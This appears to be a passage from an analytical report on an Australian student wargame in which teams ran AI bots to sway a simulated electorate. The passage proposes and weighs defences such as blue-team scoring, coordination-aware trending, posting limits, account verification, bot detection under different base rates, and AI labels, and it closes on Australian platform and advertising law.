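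Follow-up tests after about 10 and 30 days would show whether any benefit lasts. Different students should take each one, because a test can refresh people's memory of what they learned. The organisers should also ask separately about guilt over bots in a game and guilt over deceiving real people. If only the answers about the game change, the change is much less likely to mean that students have become used to real deception.

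Getting enough answers would be the hardest part. The next table uses the earlier sample-size formula, with an 80% chance of detecting each effect. The last column assumes that 32% of students complete the final survey, as in 2025.

| Effect to detect | Answers needed per group | Students to recruit per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (doubting false posts just after Bad News) | 26 | About 80 |
| 0.31 (discernment after fighting misinformation in Bad Vaxx) | 164 | About 500 |
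| 0.16 (discernment after spreading it in Bad Vaxx) | 613 | About 1,900 |

The 2025 contest had 277 students, so one round of that size could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. Adjusting for each student's score on the first test would roughly halve the number of students needed if scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.7, though assigning whole teams rather than individual students would raise it somewhat. Paying students to complete the final test would probably help more than recruiting extra teams.

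The school game has more players, and they are easier to test because they are in class. Day of AI Australia could ask half of the participating classes, chosen at random, to take the detection test just before playing Win the Farm and the other half to take it just after. Every student would still play, and comparing the two halves would show the game's immediate effect.

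## Testing defences in the next round

In 2025 the student teams attacked an electorate that nobody was defending. Vassar and colleagues want later rounds to include "blue-teaming", in which players would also earn rewards for finding and neutralising rival teams' bots during the game. They do not explain how defenders would score points or what would happen if a defender removed a genuine voter's account. Without a penalty for such mistakes, a defender could stop every bot by removing every account.

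### The edition announced for 2026

After the 2025 final, UNSW announced that the contest would return in 2026 with a new story. In July 2026 the organisers still described the blue team as a plan, and no published account shows that a university edition had taken place by early December.

Schools did get a successor, a November contest called On the Fence, which Day of AI Australia describes as "powered by" Capture the Narrative. The animals of Coolabah Creek choose between a new product called EmuLabs SuperHealth and a better-quality feed, rather than between election candidates. They were scheduled to vote on 13 November, after the students' AI agents had campaigned for two weeks.

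Students must complete a lesson on health literacy and AI before they can enter, which the 2025 university contest did not require. But their task is still to amplify some messages and suppress others, and their agents score points by being active. The agents can post, reply, like, follow and search, but the published list of actions does not include reporting or removing another account, so this version has no blue team either.

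### Scoring a blue team

An obvious model is DARPA's 2015 bot-hunting challenge, which paid one point for each bot found and took away a quarter of a point for each wrong guess. Suppose a defender thinks an account has a probability p of being a bot, and a wrong accusation costs c points. The accusation earns, on average,

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above c / (1 + c). With a penalty of a quarter of a point, it pays to accuse anyone with more than a 20% chance of being a bot.

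That was safe in DARPA's data, where only 39 of 7,038 accounts were bots and a team that accused everyone would have lost about 1,700 points. It would fail badly on Legit Social. If the 42 teams on the scoreboard each ran 40 bots, there were 1,680 bots among 4,000 voters. A defender who accused every account would silence the whole electorate and still finish 680 points ahead, gaining 1,680 and losing 1,000.

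A penalty of nine points would make an accusation worthwhile only when the defender was at least 90% sure, and a penalty of 19 would raise the threshold to 95%. The organisers would be choosing how many bots they were willing to leave alone to protect one voter. They should tell players the penalty and the reason for it, since real moderators face the same choice.

Counting bots is also a crude way to reward defenders, because some bots reach hardly anyone. The organisers know which posts each voter read, so they could give larger rewards for removing bots with many readers, and for removing bots early. At the 2025 average of about 150 posts a day, removing a bot after two days instead of at the end would prevent some 3,900 posts.

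If the same teams attacked and defended, a team could cheat by creating worthless bots for an ally to find. Separate teams of defenders would make this harder. Defending might also suit the non-technical students whom Vassar and colleagues hope to recruit, because judging whether an account looks suspicious doesn't require Python. In trials of Bad Vaxx, players who fought misinformation made better sharing decisions, which gives some reason to expect that defenders would learn more.

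If a defender wrongly removes a voter's account, the voter should be able to appeal and should keep their vote. Otherwise, wrongful removals could change the election result. The organisers should also publish how many wrongly removed voters supported each candidate. If defenders silenced 140 Hawthorne supporters and 60 Castillo supporters, the overall error rate, 5% of the electorate, would not show that most of the silenced voters supported Hawthorne.

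### Changing what trends

In the best-documented attack of 2025, one team used 39 quick likes from its own bots to send a post to the top of the trending page. Pearce told Mackey-Laws that such coordinated activity can "create the illusion of consensus". A trending algorithm could resist such attacks by giving less weight to likes from accounts that regularly act together.

The platform could find such accounts by dividing the number of posts that two accounts have both liked by the number that either has liked. Two bots that each liked 90 posts, 80 of them the same, would score 80/100, or 0.8. Two ordinary readers who each liked 90 posts, with five in common, would score 5/175, or about 0.03. If the platform treated any group with scores above 0.5 as a single supporter, the 39 likes would count as one.

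Keen supporters who like everything their candidate posts would also overlap heavily, so the rule would sometimes discount real enthusiasm. But those supporters could still post and would lose only some influence over the homepage. Because the rule's mistakes would do so little damage, I expect organisers to try this defence first.

Replaying the 2025 contest under this rule would show whether it could have stopped the tactics students used then, but not how students would adapt to it, because recorded bots cannot react. To find that out, the organisers would need to run a live round and record how long the rule kept coordinated posts off the homepage and how many genuine voters' posts it also kept off. The attempts to beat the rule would be fairly realistic even if the voters were not, because humans would be making them.

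### Posting limits and account checks

A limit on posts per account would have reduced the flood of posts. At 50 posts a day, 1,680 bots could have written at most 2.35 million posts in four weeks, a third of the actual total. But choosing a sensible limit requires knowing how often genuine users posted, and estimates for Kingston's voters range from once or twice a day to about 42 times. A limit of 50 would catch none of them at the lower rate but would silence many of the more talkative ones at the higher rate.

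On a real platform, an operator can get around a posting limit by opening more accounts. Legit Social allowed each team only 41 accounts, so a test under the same rules would make posting limits look more effective than they are. Account verification, such as a check on a phone number or identity document, is meant to counter this workaround by making each extra account harder or more expensive to obtain.

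The organisers could test both defences by replacing the cap with a budget. Suppose each team has 120 credits and an unverified account costs three, so the team can afford 40 bots. If verification raises the price to 12 credits, the team can afford only ten, and a daily limit of 50 posts per bot would hold it to 500 posts a day. In 2025, the average team on the scoreboard wrote about 6,000 a day. Teams would also have to pay to replace any bot the defenders removed, which would give them a reason to make their bots less conspicuous.

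Verification also keeps out some genuine people, including those without the right documents and those with good reason to stay anonymous. If 3% of Kingston's voters could not pass the check, 120 of them would lose their accounts, which is more than the 71-vote swing between the two elections. The organisers should therefore include such voters in the simulation and measure the harm to them, because verification would appear to have no drawbacks if every simulated voter passed automatically.

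### Automated detection and the base rate

Early bot detectors looked for signs such as very frequent posting, repeated text, odd follower counts and tightly connected groups. Ferrara (2023) explains in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* that these rules flagged some genuine users who behaved like bots and missed bots that imitated people. LLMs have since made text a weaker clue. Methods that look for whole campaigns can help, but Vassar and colleagues note that they often work only after the event and may fail against new tactics.

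Saeed, King and Huang (2025), in *ALETHEIA*, used the pattern of contacts between accounts to detect influence campaigns. Their system maps accounts as a network, linking two when one replies to, reshares or mentions the other. It learns how the accounts in known campaigns differ from the users around them. On campaigns from 2015 to 2022, its average F1 score was 96.4% on Reddit and 97.9% on Twitter, now X. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign with the share of campaign accounts that the system flags.

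These scores probably overstate how well the system would do against a new campaign. Saeed and colleagues built each network outward from accounts that the platforms had already identified. They had no Twitter posts by ordinary users, who appeared in the data only where a campaign account had contacted them, so the system may have partly learned to tell complete records from incomplete ones. Most of the campaigns also predate LLM-driven bots.

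A high score for any detector can also mislead when people far outnumber bots. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of people, and 5% of a platform's accounts are bots, a share statisticians call the base rate. Among 10,000 accounts, it flags 475 of the 500 bots. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 people, which is another 475, so half the accounts it flags belong to people.

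The next table applies the same detector to 10,000 accounts at other base rates. The 20% rate is an estimate that Vassar and colleagues cite for some election discussions on X. The last two rows assume that every team ran all 40 of its bots.

| Setting | Bots' share of accounts | Bots caught | Genuine accounts accused | Accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform with few bots | 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
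| Example above | 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| Some election discussions on X | 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| Legit Social, 42 teams | 30% | 2,810 | 352 | 11% |
| Legit Social, 108 teams | 52% | 4,933 | 240 | 5% |

A blue team that did well on Legit Social could therefore overestimate its detector. About one in nine of the detector's accusations would be wrong with 42 teams playing, but half would be wrong on a platform with 5% bots. To reduce that to one in twenty, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of people, or roughly 25 of the 9,500.

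False positives can also inflate estimates of how many bots a platform has. In the 5% example, the detector flags 950 accounts, which gives an estimate of 9.5%, nearly twice the true share. On a platform with no bots, it would still flag 5% of accounts.

The organisers could make the proportion of bots realistic by limiting each of 42 teams to five. That would put 210 bots among the 4,000 voters, or about 5% of the total. Keeping all 1,680 bots at the same proportion would require nearly 32,000 voters. With a smaller share of bots, defenders would have to search much harder for them and would see the harm that false accusations do.

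The wargame's great advantage for this work is that the organisers know who controls every account, which researchers on real platforms rarely do. However, LLMs wrote the voters' posts as well as the bots', so a detector of AI text would be useless in Kingston. A detector could also succeed by recognising quirks that the scheduling software gives the voters and that real people don't share. Training detectors in one round and testing them in another, with redesigned voters, would reveal some of this reliance on quirks. The accounts that students operated by hand would provide a small additional check.

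### Who gets called a bot

People also accuse one another without any software, and there is now good evidence about whom they suspect. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) examined records from Botometer, a public website that rated Twitter accounts from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). Filtering out bulk and automated requests left nearly 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023.

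The checked accounts had a median age of 1,418 days, compared with 728 for Twitter accounts in general, and about four times as many followers. Automatically generated names were barely more common among them. They therefore didn't fit the popular image of a bot as a new account with a string of digits in its name. They were much more likely to mention politics, cryptocurrency or promotions, and people tended to check them when they had been unusually active. People seem to suspect an account because of what it does and argues for, although the records don't cover accounts that people came across and didn't check.

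Only 16.5% of the checked accounts scored 0.8 or more, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or less. Most suspects were therefore not obvious bots, although Botometer makes mistakes, so these percentages are not counts of bots and people. Suspicion from several people was a better sign of a bot. Among accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, 28.3% scored 0.8 or more. Platforms later suspended 22.3% of this group, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts.

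Some suspicion comes from political argument. In October 2022 Elon Musk blamed a "bot attack" when his online poll about a peace plan for Ukraine went against him. Later that month, bot checks surged on Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president. Elmas shows only that the two events were close in time, but cites earlier research that found people increasingly publicly accuse opponents of being bots to discredit and dehumanise them. Accounts that mostly argued in replies also drew some of these surges, and they had the lowest bot scores of any type.

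The organisers could reproduce this risk in Kingston by giving players and voters a button for reporting accounts. A team might then try to silence a genuine critic by having its bots report the critic's account, and reports from 40 bots could easily look like 40 independent complaints. The organisers could compare a rule that acts on the number of reports with one that first discounts reports from coordinated accounts. They would need human participants to find out whether readers stop believing someone after an accusation, since LLM voters may react differently.

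An automated detector that looked for coordination could make the opposite mistake and accuse thousands of people whom almost nobody had suspected. Elmas found that fans of K-pop and other entertainment rarely attracted checks, although they often post heavily and repetitively under pseudonyms.

### Labels on AI content

A label leaves a post in place and lets readers judge it for themselves. In a 2026 experiment that Elmas describes, labelling content as AI-generated made it seem less authentic but made nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels could therefore help the bots that escape them.

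Suppose, for illustration, that a label cuts a bot post's influence by 30% and that each unlabelled bot post becomes 10% more influential. If the platform labels 60 of every 100 bot posts, their combined influence falls by 14%. If it labels only 20, their combined influence rises by 2%. With these numbers, labelling increases the bots' combined influence unless the platform labels at least a quarter of their posts. Labels may also reduce influence very little, since earlier work found that an AI label did not make a message less persuasive.

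Kingston is less suited to testing AI labels than any other defence, because every voter there runs on an LLM and an honest label would appear on nearly every account. The organisers could label campaign accounts instead, but the voters' response would mostly reflect how their model handled the word "campaign". A better test would show the students' posts to real people, vary the share of posts that are labelled, and measure how authentic the posts seem and whether people's opinions change.

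### Australian rules at the end of 2026

Australia's largest recent change is the Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms, which Parliament passed in November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). According to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*, providers of social media, games, apps and AI chatbots must protect users from seriously harmful material and conduct, and deal with risks from their own features. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists risk assessments and complaint processes among the bill's main provisions. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* put the maximum proposed penalty at A$109.2 million.

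Whether this duty would apply to a network of political bots depends on what counts as seriously harmful. Threats against a candidate seem much more likely to qualify than a false claim about a transport policy.

MacroBusiness' *AI bots to guard Albo's Ministry of Truth* (2026), an opinion piece, accused the government of trying to censor debate. It objected to the bill's broad definitions of "harm" and "misinformation" and to the discretion it would give the communications minister and the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety. The House of Representatives amended the bill after the article appeared in September, so the criticism may not fit the final wording. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because a platform that risks a huge fine for leaving something up, and nothing for wrongly taking it down, has an incentive to remove too much, as does a blue team with no penalty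 for mistakes. A complaint process helps only if it restores a wrongly removed account before the vote.

South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory prohibit misleading political advertising. A supporter of such laws argues in The New Daily's *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (2026) that South Australia's 40 years of experience show they can work. New South Wales, which votes in March 2027, has no such law. Neither major party committed to one after a petition with more than 31,500 signatures led to a parliamentary debate, according to The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026). The usual objection is that somebody has to rule on what is misleading in the middle of a campaign. These laws also target advertising, so they might not cover bots like Kingston's, which wrote ordinary posts.

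The electoral commissioner, Jeff Pope, has warned that AI in campaigns is increasing misinformation and making threats against political figures worse. The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) reports that he does not think he is solely responsible for fixing the problem.

A simulation could contribute most to the risk assessments. A platform could let hired teams attack a copy of its trending system, with a realistic share of bots. It could then report how often the teams reached the homepage and how many genuine accounts its defences removed for every 100 bots. Regulators could use those figures to compare designs and check that a platform was not meeting its duty by removing too much. A simulation cannot settle whether a particular advertisement is misleading, or how many wrongly silenced speakers a democracy should accept. Lawmakers also could not use it to estimate how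 many votes a defence would protect until its simulated voters responded to posts as real people do.
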